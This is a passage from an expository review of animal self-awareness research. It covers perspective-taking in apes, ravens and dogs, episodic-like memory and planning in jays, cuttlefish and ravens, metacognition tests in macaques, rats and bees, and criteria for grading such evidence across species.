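The result is fairly fragile. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during those six seconds, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues note that looking time has also been the more consistent measure in similar studies of humans, but attempts to reproduce this version of the video test with humans have often failed. Earlier goggles tests with chimpanzees also had mixed results. They did not prefer to beg from a person whose visor was see-through. But when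 they competed with a person for food, they preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than an identical-looking one they had seen through.

### Ravens, dogs and lines of sight

Bugnyar and colleagues designed a test with no other animal present. They used hand-raised ravens and two rooms joined by windows whose covers had peepholes. First, they recorded how the ravens hid food when the windows were open and other ravens could watch, and when the windows were closed and the ravens hiding food could only hear the others. They then taught each raven to look through a peephole to find out where a person in the next room was hiding cheese. One raven was afraid of the peepholes, which left nine.

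In the test, the covers were closed, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played a raven's calls and wingbeats. The ravens finished hiding their food faster than when the windows had been closed, and returned less often to improve the hiding places. They behaved much as they did when other ravens could see them, although with nine birds the researchers could have missed a modest difference. No other raven was visible, so the birds could not have been responding to another raven's gaze.

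The ravens did not, however, show that they had worked out what a rival could see through the peephole. Much of the room could not be seen through it, but they hid food in an average of 1.8 places inside the visible area and 2.8 outside it, which is not a reliable difference. Bugnyar and colleagues reasonably reply that we do not know how well adult humans would do on this. The experiment also did not test the ravens with an open peephole and silence, so they might have been more careful whenever the hole was open, whether or not they thought a rival was there, because during training there had always been a person on the other side.

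Dogs may avoid being seen without working out what a person can see. In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) let dogs explore a room with two plates, where they could see a person chopping carrots only from beside one plate. The person later forbade them to take sausage from either plate and left. When the dogs then heard a recording of chopping, 28 of 36 went first to the plate from which they had not been able to see the person. When the recording was of street noise, 20 of 37 did. The dogs might have reasoned that the person could see them at the other plate, or they might have avoided the place from which they had seen the person, which requires only their own point of view. Huber and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Similarly, a raven could be guarding its food whenever it can see into the next room.

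Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, adapted the goggles test for 92 pet dogs, using tunnels of different colours with a see-through or opaque screen inside. The dogs learned which screen was which and remembered it when they could no longer see the screens, but they did not use this knowledge to judge what others could see, whether cooperating or competing.

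### Does experience projection require a self?

Even if apes use their own experience of a barrier to predict what someone else will do, they might not represent themselves as having had that experience. A shopper who finds a door locked can predict that the next customer won't get in, using only what she learned about the door. Similarly, an ape might learn that a cloth blocks the view and combine this with a general rule that people search for something where they last had a clear view of it. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment does not rule this out. However, they cite a separate study, in which chimpanzees gestured to humans in mirrors, as evidence that chimpanzees can distinguish seeing from a direct line of gaze.

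The dogs' failure suggests that applying such a lesson to others isn't automatic. If the apes' result holds up, they did something the dogs did not. But that difference might reflect a better grasp of how barriers affect other people, which would be evidence of the apes' understanding of others, not of themselves.

Hauser thinks the jays do represent themselves. He suggests that they keep track of where each bird last saw food. A jay might record, for example, that a certain rival last saw worms in the first tray. To predict the rival's behaviour from its own, the jay has to compare this record with what it knows itself, so it needs a matching record about itself. It would then represent itself as one knower among others, which is social self-awareness in a strong sense.

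But the jay may not need the second record. It could follow the rule "if the worms are still where the rival saw them, move them", which requires it to know where the worms are, but not that it is the one who knows. Only thieves protect their food, so Hauser thinks that jays predict others' behaviour from their own. But the thieves may merely have learned that trays can move.

Birch and colleagues count experience projection towards selfhood. But if an animal has learned only about barriers or thieves, its success is evidence of social cognition and should not raise its selfhood score.

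A better test would make the outcome depend on a trait of the animal itself, such as its height. For example, a tall ape might be able to see over a wall that a short ape cannot. If the tall ape has learned only that this wall does not block the view, it should expect the short ape to see over it too. If it expects the short ape to see nothing, it has taken account of the difference between them. The short ape should be new to the wall, so that the tall one cannot have learned how it behaves there. The experimenters would also have to rule out that the tall ape was applying a general rule that short animals cannot see over high walls, perhaps by raising the tall ape's own platform and checking whether its predictions for an ape on the ground stayed the same.

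## Do animals represent their own past and future?

An animal that uses its own experience of a barrier or a theft must remember something from that experience, but it need not remember having had it. People can also know about events in their own past without remembering them. A woman may know where and when she was born because her parents told her, but she can go back in her mind to her last birthday. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished *semantic memory*, which is knowledge of facts, from *episodic memory*, which is memory of events one has lived through.

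Tulving held that episodic memory comes with *autonoetic*, or "self-knowing", consciousness. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes this as awareness of oneself as continuous through time, as the same self who lived through an event, now remembers it and will exist tomorrow. Psychologists call revisiting one's past or imagining one's future with this awareness *mental time travel*.

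People can lose episodic memory but keep many other abilities. In *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Davies and Clayton (2024) describe Clive Wearing, who lost his hippocampus, a brain region vital for memory, to a viral infection. He could still hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgot events within seconds and could not imagine his future.

Researchers can test what an animal remembers about an event because the memory can change what the animal does. It is much harder to say how an animal would act differently if it were aware that the event had happened to *it*. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes an imaginary talking rat that learned yesterday to press a lever. The rat might explain that pressing the lever brings food without remembering ever having pressed it. It would press the lever whether or not it remembered doing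 so before, which is why researchers speak of episodic-*like* memory in animals.

### What jays hid, where and when

In 1998, Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub-jays remember what they have hidden, where and how long ago. Jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot, and one group learned this over several trials. Each bird then hid worms in one side of a tray and peanuts in the other, 120 hours apart, and searched the tray four hours after the second session. By then the worms were either four hours old and fresh or 124 hours old and rotten, depending on which food the bird had hidden first. Before the final tests, the experimenters removed all the food and changed the sand so that the birds could not rely on sight or smell.

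Four of the five birds in this group searched the worm side first when the worms should have been fresh, but all five began with the peanut side when the worms should have been rotten. Another group had never learned that worms rot, because the experimenters had always swapped the old worms for fresh ones. These birds searched the worm side first in both tests, so the first group had probably not just forgotten the older worms.

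The jays could also have succeeded by searching wherever they had hidden food most recently, since that was the right side in both tests. They had little chance to learn this rule, though, because in their earliest trials they hid both foods in quick succession. Later findings also count against it. Jays can learn to look for worms after a long wait but not after a short one, according to *Why might animals remember?*, and they change their expectations about hidden food if they discover that other food of the same kind has rotted unexpectedly fast. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) replicated the original result and addressed some other explanations in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*.

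There is good evidence that jays take account of how long ago they hid food, but they may not relive the moment of hiding it. Zentall points out that an animal trained on such a task could update its knowledge as time passes. A person can likewise know that the milk in the fridge is off without recalling the trip to the shop. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) presents a model of how a bird might do this. In the model, the bird stores hiding events in an associative network and can work out the age of a memory from it without reliving the event.

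Failures on memory tasks are also hard to interpret. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, the apes found their rewards by associating them with locations. But Davies and Clayton note that humans, who certainly have episodic memory, also fail some of these tasks.

### Questions an animal does not expect

An animal that expects a memory test can choose its response in advance and later carry it out without recalling the event. To prevent this, researchers test the animal on something it had no reason to memorise, like asking a friend what she had for dinner last night.

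Zentall and colleagues taught pigeons to choose a red light if they had just pecked at a pattern and a green light if they had just held back. The pigeons then saw a yellow light that always came before food and a blue light that never did. Pigeons tend to peck at signals of food even when pecking gains them nothing, so they pecked at the yellow light and not at the blue one. When the red and green lights unexpectedly appeared, the pigeons chose according to whether they had pecked. In a later experiment, they were correct more than 71 per cent of the time when indicating which side they had pecked, although the side had been irrelevant to their task.

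These experiments are more relevant to self-awareness than the ones with jays and worms, because the pigeon has to remember its own action. But it only has to remember the action briefly, and it might respond to a lingering effect of having pecked, such as a feeling in its neck, without representing a past event.

A 2024 experiment with rats makes this kind of explanation less likely. The rats learned to pick out the third-from-last smell in lists of varying length. Later, while the rats looked for food in a maze, the experimenters scented the places they visited and then unexpectedly tested them on those smells. All the rats chose correctly, and the result was essentially the same after a 15-minute delay. Zentall concludes that the rats replayed the sequence in memory. If so, they came closer to human recollection than the pigeons did. But they replayed a series of smells, and may not have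 represented themselves as having smelled them.

### Seen or smelt?

Cuttlefish are molluscs, very distantly related to birds and mammals, and have no hippocampus. In *Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish* (2013), Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues report that cuttlefish nevertheless keep track of what they ate, where and how long ago. Each day, one place in the tank provided crab and another provided shrimp, which the cuttlefish preferred. Crab was available again at every visit, but shrimp only after three hours. After one hour the cuttlefish almost always returned to the crab, and after three hours to the shrimp.

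The earlier study tested only three cuttlefish, according to National Geographic's *Cuttlefish Remember What, Where and When They Ate*. They might also have used hunger as a cue, having learned that shrimp is available once they are hungry again. A later study tested 24 cuttlefish, half of them very old, and the old ones remembered as well as the young, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ageing cuttlefish can remember the details of last week’s dinner*. Episodic memory in humans declines with age, so cuttlefish may be using a different kind of memory to pass the same kind of test. Poncet, Desnous and colleagues (2022) studied octopuses, which are relatives of cuttlefish, and found in *Unruly octopuses are the rule* that only one octopus in seven learned when each food would return. The others used simpler strategies, such as going back to a pot that had held food the day before.

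*Source memory* is memory of how one learned something, such as by sight or smell. It is a promising place to look for self-awareness because having seen a crab, for example, is a fact about the observer rather than the crab. Birch and colleagues consider it suggestive but not conclusive evidence of conscious recall.

Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020), in *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, trained nine cuttlefish to approach one panel after seeing a crab, another after smelling one, and a third after neither. After an hour's wait, all nine chose correctly, and after three hours, eight did. But with shrimp, which was not used in training, only five chose correctly after one hour and three after three hours, about what guessing would produce. The cuttlefish had apparently learned how to respond to the sight and smell of crab rather than a general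 rule about seeing and smelling.

The researchers then trained six cuttlefish, most of them from the same group, with crabs, shrimp and fish. All five that took the final test chose correctly for a new kind of prey three hours after meeting it. Five animals guessing between two panels would all be right about 3 per cent of the time, so these cuttlefish do seem to have learned the general rule. But they may not have recalled the earlier experience, because they had long practice in choosing panels and could have chosen one as soon as they saw or smelt the prey. Billard and colleagues also acknowledge that the cuttlefish may have chosen whichever sense felt more familiar. They propose presenting two items, one to each sense, and then testing the cuttlefish on either the first or the second.

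Davies and Clayton report that rats can distinguish information they generated themselves from information an experimenter generated. This seems to require remembering their own part in an event, although the rats might instead tell the two apart by how each felt at the time.

### Planning for breakfast

A bird that builds a nest prepares for the future, but it may do so by instinct. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act to meet a need they do not currently feel. In 2007, Raby, Clayton and colleagues tested this with eight scrub-jays. The birds spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they did not. They could eat for the rest of the day. After several days, the experimenters gave them pine nuts in the evening. The jays hid more nuts in the compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast.

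Association alone could explain this result. The empty compartment may have reminded the jays of being hungry and so prompted them to hide food there. This doesn't explain a second experiment, in which one compartment always provided peanuts in the morning and the other always provided kibble. The jays hid more kibble in the peanut compartment and more peanuts in the kibble compartment. But a bird with an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around would do the same without imagining the next morning.

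The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that jays had not shown that they anticipate wanting a specific food later, because they did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable (*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* summarises their argument). Others suspect that jays plan only when hiding food, which they depend on to survive. Canada jays, which also hide food, did not pass the breakfast test.

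In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) avoided food-hiding by giving five ravens tasks for which the species has no known predisposition. Some learned to open a box with a stone of a particular size, and some to trade a token for food. Ravens seldom use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Each raven saw the box, or the person who traded, when it had no stone or token. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. It could use its choice only after a delay, and in two of the experiments the tray also held a piece of food it could take instead.

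| | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 89% | 99% |
| 17-hour delay | 94% | 100% |
| 15-minute delay, with food on the tray | 74% | 73% |
| Short delay, with food on the tray | 100% | 100% |

The ravens chose correctly from their first trials, before they could have learned that keeping the object would bring a reward later. Redshaw and colleagues replied in 2017 that there might be simpler explanations. One is that the stone and the token had become attractive during training, when they brought food and the other objects did not. Success on the first trials does not rule this out, because the training came before them.

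The last two rows of the table are Kabadayi and Osvath's best evidence against this explanation. If the objects were attractive in themselves, the ravens should have chosen them equally often whatever the delay. However, in the short-delay experiment the ravens had just walked past the box or the trader, and seeing it may have made the stone or token more tempting. Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) stood by their interpretation in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. The experiments weaken the claim that crows and their relatives plan only when hiding food, but they don't refute it, because the ravens saved their stones and tokens by hiding them.

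*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) was an attempt to settle the matter, co-authored by Suddendorf and Clayton, who had taken opposite sides. The crows saw an apparatus with food in it, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Davies and Clayton consider this the strongest evidence of planning in animals, because the crows prepared for different possibilities and the controls ruled out simple associations. But a crow could pick the right tool by remembering which apparatus it had just seen and knowing which tool works with it, without imagining itself using the tool later.

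*Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* (Kaufmann, 2021) describes Santino, a zoo chimpanzee who collected stones, hid them and later threw them at visitors. He was calm while he gathered the stones and became agitated only when he threw them, so his mood at the time was probably not why he gathered them. But he had years to learn that stones within reach are useful when a crowd arrives.

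### Does memory of the past require a self?

If Tulving is right, human episodic memory is a form of self-awareness. To remember a party as part of my own past, I must represent the person at the party as the same person who is now remembering it. Pendleton and Clayton observe that the metaphor of mental time travel implies a traveller. Planning for a need one does not yet feel may also require a persisting self. It is hard to see why a well-fed jay would care about tomorrow's hunger unless it took that hunger to be its own.

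But an animal can link events over time without representing itself. A jay never has another bird's memories, so it doesn't need to mark its memories as its own. They could be like photographs, which show a scene from the photographer's position without showing the photographer. Likewise, a jay might expect a room to have no food in the morning, and find that bad enough to act on, without thinking of itself as the bird that will be hungry. Kaufmann similarly holds that animals represent durations and the order of events although they cannot reason about time itself.

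Mental time travel in Tulving's sense therefore belongs in a profile of self-awareness, but nobody has shown that an animal does it. On the broader version of Khvatov's rule, episodic-like memory and planning count only when they require information about the animal itself, so this dimension is much narrower than Birch and colleagues' temporality. The ravens' planning with stones and the jays' memory of worms do not qualify. The pigeons' memory of pecking and the rats' memory of what they found out for themselves may qualify, unless lingering sensations explain them. The cuttlefish are a borderline case, because they may remember a smell without remembering that they smelt it.

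An experiment could test the narrower capacity by varying only *who* did something. A raven first watches two other ravens open boxes and learns that each box refills only for the bird that opened it. It then opens one box itself and sees a partner open another. If it later returns to its own box, it may be applying to its own past a rule it learned about others. Since ravens might simply like returning to boxes they have opened, a second group should learn the opposite rule, that a box refills only for a bird that did *not* open it. To follow whichever rule they had learned, ravens would have to remember who opened which box and recognise that the rule covers them too. If they could apply the rule to an unfamiliar raven but not to themselves, even though they remembered what was in each box and when it was opened, that would favour treating temporality as a separate dimension.

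## Do animals monitor what they know?

An animal can remember where its food is without being able to tell whether it remembers. Telling whether it remembers is a form of *metacognition*, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive states. A student uses metacognition when she skips an exam question because she realizes she can't recall the answer.

Animals can't report how sure they are, so experimenters give them something useful to do when they are unsure. In an *opt-out* test, an animal can decline a hard problem and take a small, guaranteed reward. In an *information-seeking* test, it can look for the answer before it chooses. Most of the evidence from monkeys comes from rhesus macaques, which need training to recognise themselves in a mirror.

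### Opting out

In a typical opt-out test of memory, a monkey sees a picture on a screen, waits, and then has to pick the same picture from several. A correct choice earns a favourite food and a mistake earns nothing. On some trials, the monkey may decline the test and get a less attractive food for certain. On the others, called *forced* trials, it must take the test.

A hypothetical monkey has to choose between two pictures. It is right 90 per cent of the time when its memory is strong, but when its memory is weak it guesses and is right half the time. Half the trials have a short delay and half have a long one. Its memory is strong on 80 per cent of trials after a short delay and on 40 per cent after a long one. The table shows how accurate the monkey would be under different rules for declining tests.

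| | All trials | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced trials | 74% | 82% | 66% |
| Chosen trials, if it declines at random | 74% | 82% | 66% |
| Chosen trials, if it declines after every long delay | 82% | 82% | none |
| Chosen trials, if it declines whenever its memory is weak | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Forced trials include both tests the monkey would have accepted and tests it would have declined. If its choice to decline is unrelated to its chances of success, it should do equally well on chosen and forced trials. Higher accuracy on chosen trials is therefore the key result. But a monkey that only avoids long delays also does better on chosen trials, scoring 82 per cent across all delays against 74 per cent on forced trials, so experimenters have to compare trials of equal difficulty. After the same delay, only the monkey that responds to its own memory does better on the tests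 it chose.

Robert Hampton used this design with rhesus macaques in 2001. He lengthened the delay until they often made mistakes but still did better than chance, then let them accept or decline tests before seeing them. Hampton reports in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* that they were more accurate on tests they accepted than on forced ones. They also declined more often after longer delays. On some trials, he left out the first picture, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the great majority of those tests.

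In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) tested rats on the length of sounds. The rats had learned to classify sounds of 2 to 3.6 seconds as short and sounds of 4.4 to 8 seconds as long, according to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*. A correct answer earned a lot of food, a mistake earned none, and declining the test earned a little. The rats declined more often when a sound was hard to classify, such as one of 4.4 seconds. They were also much more likely to answer correctly when they chose to take a test than when they had to, according to National Geographic's *Rats check their own knowledge before taking a test*.

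Clint Perry and Andrew Barron trained honey bees to find the correct combination of shapes and let them opt out by leaving the test chamber. The bees left without choosing more often when the task was harder, according to Macquarie University's *honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*. Barron took this as a sign that they chose only when they were confident. But the bees might instead have learned that certain displays often led to mistakes. In *What Bees Don't Know Can Help Them*, Perry doubts that this explanation is simpler, since the bees would still have to tell difficult trials from easy ones and treat them differently. Even if he is right, the explanation could still be true.

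### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter devised the best-known information-seeking test in 2001. An experimenter put food in one of two tubes, either in view of an ape or behind a screen. The ape could choose only one tube, but it could bend down and look inside first. The three chimpanzees and three orangutans looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. On those trials, they found the food 83 per cent of the time if they looked and 45 per cent if they did not, which is close to guessing. They sometimes failed after looking because a barrier inside some tubes hid the food.

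An ape could do this without monitoring its knowledge, by searching until it sees food and then choosing that place. An ape that watched someone hide the food has already seen it, so it doesn't need to search. This rule doesn't explain why, after finding the first tube empty, the apes chose the other one without looking inside on 27 per cent of trials. In a second experiment, with 11 chimpanzees and three tubes, three chimpanzees never looked. When the others found the food on their first look, they still kept searching about half the time, which neither the rule nor good monitoring would predict.

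Later experiments give better reasons to reject the rule. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe a study in which looking took more effort. The apes looked less when they had seen the food being hidden, but kept looking when they had not. Apes that could locate food by its rattle also looked less after hearing it. Apes search in a similar way for tools, not just food. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* reports that they looked more often when a tool was completely hidden than when part of it was visible.

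Macaques can search selectively without laboratory training. Subias and colleagues describe a field experiment in which free-living rhesus macaques searched for food in two tubes arranged in a V. Monkeys that had not seen the food hidden tended to go first to the point of the V, where they could look into both tubes, while those that had seen it tended to go straight to the correct end. Each monkey had only one trial, so it had no chance to learn from rewards when to look.

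### Simpler explanations and controls

The first experiment on animal metacognition, published in 1995, shows that the results of an opt-out test can have many explanations. A dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if the tone was 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used the third paddle most when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz, where it often made mistakes.

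Hampton gives three explanations that do not involve introspection. The dolphin might have learned that tones just below 2,100 hertz seldom brought a reward. It might have noticed its own hesitation, which tended to occur on hard trials, and learned to press the third paddle in response. Or the cause might have been *response competition*, meaning that the dolphin was more likely to press the third paddle when a tone gave it no stronger tendency to press either of the first two.

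The first explanation combines two possibilities, that the animal avoids certain stimuli and that past rewards taught it to do so. Experimenters can test both by changing the stimuli. A dolphin that had learned which tones to avoid would have to learn new ones if the tones changed to around 3,100 hertz, but one that had learned to decline when unsure would not. Foote and Crystal did not run a comparable test with new sounds, so their rats may have learned to avoid particular durations. Hampton's macaques saw new pictures every day, and they declined tests when there had been no picture.

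Researchers can also vary how well an animal remembers something without the test display giving this away. In a 1998 experiment, monkeys saw four shapes one after another, drawn at random from a set of 101, and were then tested on whether a further shape had been among them. They remembered the first and last shapes better than the middle ones, and they declined tests on the middle ones more often. The shape on the screen gave no clue to its position in the list. In another experiment, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to its brain, and the monkey still declined tests appropriately.

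Some experimenters limit what animals can learn from rewards by holding back all the rewards and penalties for a run of trials and then delivering them together. This makes it hard for the animal to connect a particular stimulus with its result.

Another control tests whether an animal can transfer a way of expressing confidence to a new kind of problem. Nate Kornell and colleagues taught macaques to bet on their judgements about what they saw, then tested whether they could also bet on their memory. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes the memory test, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, it touched one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong, and the low-confidence symbol always brought a small reward. The monkeys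 bet high more often after correct answers than after mistakes, so they had carried the skill over to memory.

This transfer makes it unlikely that the monkeys had only learned which pictures to bet on. But they took longer to give wrong answers, and they could have used their own slowness as a cue in both tasks. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown found only provisional evidence that macaques use a general private signal such as uncertainty. In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton (2019) likewise describes transfer between different kinds of task as at least weak.

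The timing of the choice affects whether hesitation or response competition could explain it. If an animal bets after answering, the bet no longer competes with the answer, but the animal has already had a chance to hesitate. Hampton's experiment is particularly strong because his macaques accepted or declined the test before seeing it, when they had nothing to hesitate over and no answer to compete with the choice.

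Even so, a monkey might learn to decline whenever it feels drowsy or distracted, because it usually fails tests in that state. It would then be using its general alertness as the cue rather than its memory. The trials without a picture make this less likely, since this explanation would require the monkeys to become less alert just because no picture appeared.

Response competition is harder to rule out in the tube experiments, because an ape can look and choose at almost the same time. If competition explained the results, a better reward should make the ape reach for a tube sooner and look less. In the one ape study to test this, the apes looked more when the reward was better. They may have been checking more carefully because more was at stake, or they may just have enjoyed looking at good food.

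Researchers disagreed about how much these controls had achieved. Two years after their rat study, Crystal and Foote (2009) used formal models in *Metacognition in Animals* and concluded that simple mechanisms could explain the data from all existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) replied in *Animal Metacognition* that learned associations explain some of the important results poorly. Subias and colleagues now describe a consensus that simple associations cannot fully explain how primates behave in these tests. The case is strongest for rhesus macaques because they have passed several kinds of test with different controls.

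### Species that do badly

Tufted capuchins use tools, but they do much worse than macaques on tests of metacognition. In one experiment, they looked into transparent tubes when they could already see the food, and into bent tubes where looking could never help. When looking took more effort, they looked less, whether or not they had seen the food being hidden. They also seldom used the option to decline a difficult discrimination, even when mistakes carried a penalty.

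Capuchins may still monitor some of what they know. They tolerate risk well, so they might notice that they are unsure and take the test anyway. In one study, they did a memory task in one place and had to go to another to collect any reward before they learned whether they were right. Their movements suggested that they could judge their own success, though less precisely than chimpanzees could.

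Results in other species are also uneven. Pigeons can report whether they have just pecked, but early experiments failed to show that they decline tests when their memory is poor. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, a 2023 pilot study, reports that later experiments with different tasks had more success. The study tested four rats, and none looked for information it would need later, although rats have passed opt-out tests. The evidence in dogs is relatively weak, and the one study of lemurs found no evidence.

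Even apes don't succeed in every test. Orangutans and gorillas could choose between a hidden reward of two grapes and a visible reward of one. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked information about the other cups. But when they had to decide before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately. These experiments used far less training than those with macaques. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that the usual opt-out test takes many hundreds of trials to learn, which is why researchers have avoided giving it to apes in exactly that form. Macaques' better results on opt-out tests may therefore be partly due to practice.

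### Carruthers's objection

Suppose a macaque declines a test because its memory is weak, and no outside cue, past reward or hesitation explains the choice. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the macaque still need not be thinking about its memory. A *first-order* thought is about the world, such as "this test will probably go badly". A *second-order* thought is about one's own mind, such as "I don't remember the picture". Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that first-order estimates of risk explain opting out better than second-order thoughts do. They attribute information seeking to something like curiosity, which makes an animal wonder where the food is without thinking about whether it knows.

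A simple calculation shows what an animal needs to decide well. If a correct answer is worth *R*, a mistake is worth nothing and declining is worth *r*, the animal should take the test when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

*pR* > *r*

If the favourite food is worth twice as much as the certain one, the animal should accept the test when *p*, its chance of earning the favourite food, is above one half. It therefore needs to estimate *p* on each trial. But *p* is the probability of a future outcome, and the animal can estimate it without representing the state of its own memory.

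Controls for associative learning do not answer this objection, because Carruthers does not rely on associative learning. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he even endorses criticism of associative explanations of the primate data. He distinguishes controlling one's own mental processes from representing mental states as mental states, and asks researchers to study the two separately.

Two findings suggest that confidence comes from a partly separate process and does not just reflect how strong a memory is. Macaques were more confident when pictures had higher contrast, although contrast did not affect their accuracy. Temporarily shutting down parts of a monkey's frontal cortex impaired its judgements of its own memory but left the memory intact. However, a separate process for estimating risk could also explain both findings. High contrast could make it overestimate the chance of success,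 and shutting down parts of the frontal cortex could disrupt it.

Another reply is that some animals may know *what* they don't know. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, a 2025 study, argues that an animal may be aware of missing a specific piece of information if it searches only when it lacks that information and looks where it can find it. A vague feeling of unease would not easily explain such a search. However, curiosity can also be specific. A monkey that wonders whether a tool has a hook may inspect its end without representing the fact that it doesn't know.

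Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "metacognition". Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, notes that some researchers define it as knowing what one knows, while others include any monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity. Macaques very probably have metacognition in the broader sense, but nobody has shown that they have it in the narrower sense.

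### Monitoring one's mind without a concept of it

Carruthers may be right about what the macaque represents, but the information it uses comes from its own memory. In Hampton's experiment, the screen looked the same before every test, so a monkey could judge its chances of success accurately only by using what it remembered. The monkey could use this information, like other self-specifying information, without representing itself.

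This monitoring belongs in any profile that covers an animal's own mental states, but it is a modest kind of introspection. DeGrazia expresses the monkey's awareness as "I am not sure which answer is right", but "this test will probably go badly" would fit its behaviour just as well.

To think of itself as a thinker, an animal would have to represent its memories or beliefs as its own, as possibly wrong, and as different from what others may believe. Subias and colleagues report that Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues tested something close to this with chimpanzees and children. Each participant chose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows. The experimenters then turned the boxes, and lenses in the windows made the other reward look larger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds often looked into the boxes from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment,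 a partner who had seen the contents pointed to the other box. This time even the three-year-olds tended to check again, while the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. The chimpanzees may have paid little attention to pointing. But if they understood what their partner meant, they rechecked when their own evidence conflicted and not when another individual disagreed.

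## How can test results become comparable species profiles?

We cannot directly compare a dog stepping off a mat, a jay moving its worms and a chimpanzee looking into a tube before choosing, although all three actions are relevant to self-awareness. To compare the species, researchers have to score each result on some dimension and record how much they trust it. At each step, they can mistake a difference between experiments for one between species.

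### Choosing a test that suits the species

Khvatov recommends testing a species through the senses it normally uses to perceive its own body and signals, on a problem that matters in its ordinary life. This rules out judging dogs by mirrors alone. But even within one species, the details of the apparatus can change the result.

Kopp, Ebel and colleagues (2021), in *Small Mirrors Do the Trick*, gave 47 zoo chimpanzees a body-sized mirror, fixed outside the glass of their enclosure, for an hour on each of two days. On two further days, they gave each chimpanzee a hand mirror of 12 by 8 centimetres. Eleven chimpanzees used the large mirror to explore their own bodies, mostly the face and mouth, and 17 used the small ones. Nine of the 20 that explored themselves did so only with a hand mirror, so a test with the large mirror alone would have missed them.

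The chimpanzees were also far more interested in the hand mirrors than in the large one. The median animal spent about eight minutes on the hand mirrors over the two hours, compared with 40 seconds on the large mirror. Nine animals threatened or attacked the large mirror, but none attacked a hand mirror. Competition for space doesn't explain the difference, because the area in front of the large mirror was empty 73 per cent of the time on average.

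However, the large mirror always came first, so the chimpanzees may have been learning how reflections work before they got the hand mirrors. Kopp and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because interest fell from the first day to the second with each kind of mirror. But an animal can lose interest in something it has learned from. The study also had no control object without a reflection, and its count included chimpanzees that explored themselves only once. It is better evidence that the choice of mirror matters than it is of how many chimpanzees recognise themselves.

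Hand mirrors would also disadvantage dogs and most birds, which can't easily hold and turn them. If researchers improved the test only for apes, the apparent gap between apes and other animals would grow.

A gorilla called Mopie got different results in different studies. When he was 22, he touched a mark on his brow about as much without a mirror as with one. Three years later, other researchers trained him to remove dots from his enclosure and his body, and he then used a mirror to find and remove a sticker. The training may have made him care about marks, or it may have taught him little more than how to pass the test.

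### Grading the evidence

Khvatov sorts evidence into three grades and says what each would look like for each of his modules.

| Module | Strong | Suggestive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | First attempts go to openings that fit the animal's own body, including new ones | It tells openings that fit from those that don't, but only after learning or with few controls | It takes the largest opening, or changes course after a collision |
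| Body weight | It moves off an object or picks a suitable support before failing | It does so only after feedback | It reacts to resistance, a command or repeated failure |
| Agency | It behaves differently when it loses control of an event, even if rewards stay the same | It notices that its action and the event go together, but with few controls | It has learned that an action pays |
| Appearance | It uses a mirror to touch a mark on its body that it cannot feel or smell | It tests whether the reflection moves with it, or inspects itself, but doesn't touch the mark | It reacts socially, the mark irritates it, or training explains the response |
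| Own signals | It responds to a change in its own signal but not to the same change in another's | It tells its own signal from others', but with few controls | Novelty, familiarity or intensity explains the response |

These criteria cover how an animal succeeds as well as whether it succeeds, but they can be too coarse. The macaques in Shanghai needed training to pass the mark test, which suggests the lowest grade, yet the training doesn't fully explain why they went on to inspect the rest of their bodies.

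Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, used a points system instead. They scored 21 gorilla studies on 15 criteria, with one point for each. Eight apply to any mirror study:

- at least two gorillas see the mirror together
- they have at least 50 hours with it
- angled mirrors or live video reduce eye contact
- the researchers test more than one animal
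- they film the sessions
- raters who don't know the conditions score the films
- the animals had an adequate social upbringing
- they are at least five years old

The other seven apply only to mark tests:

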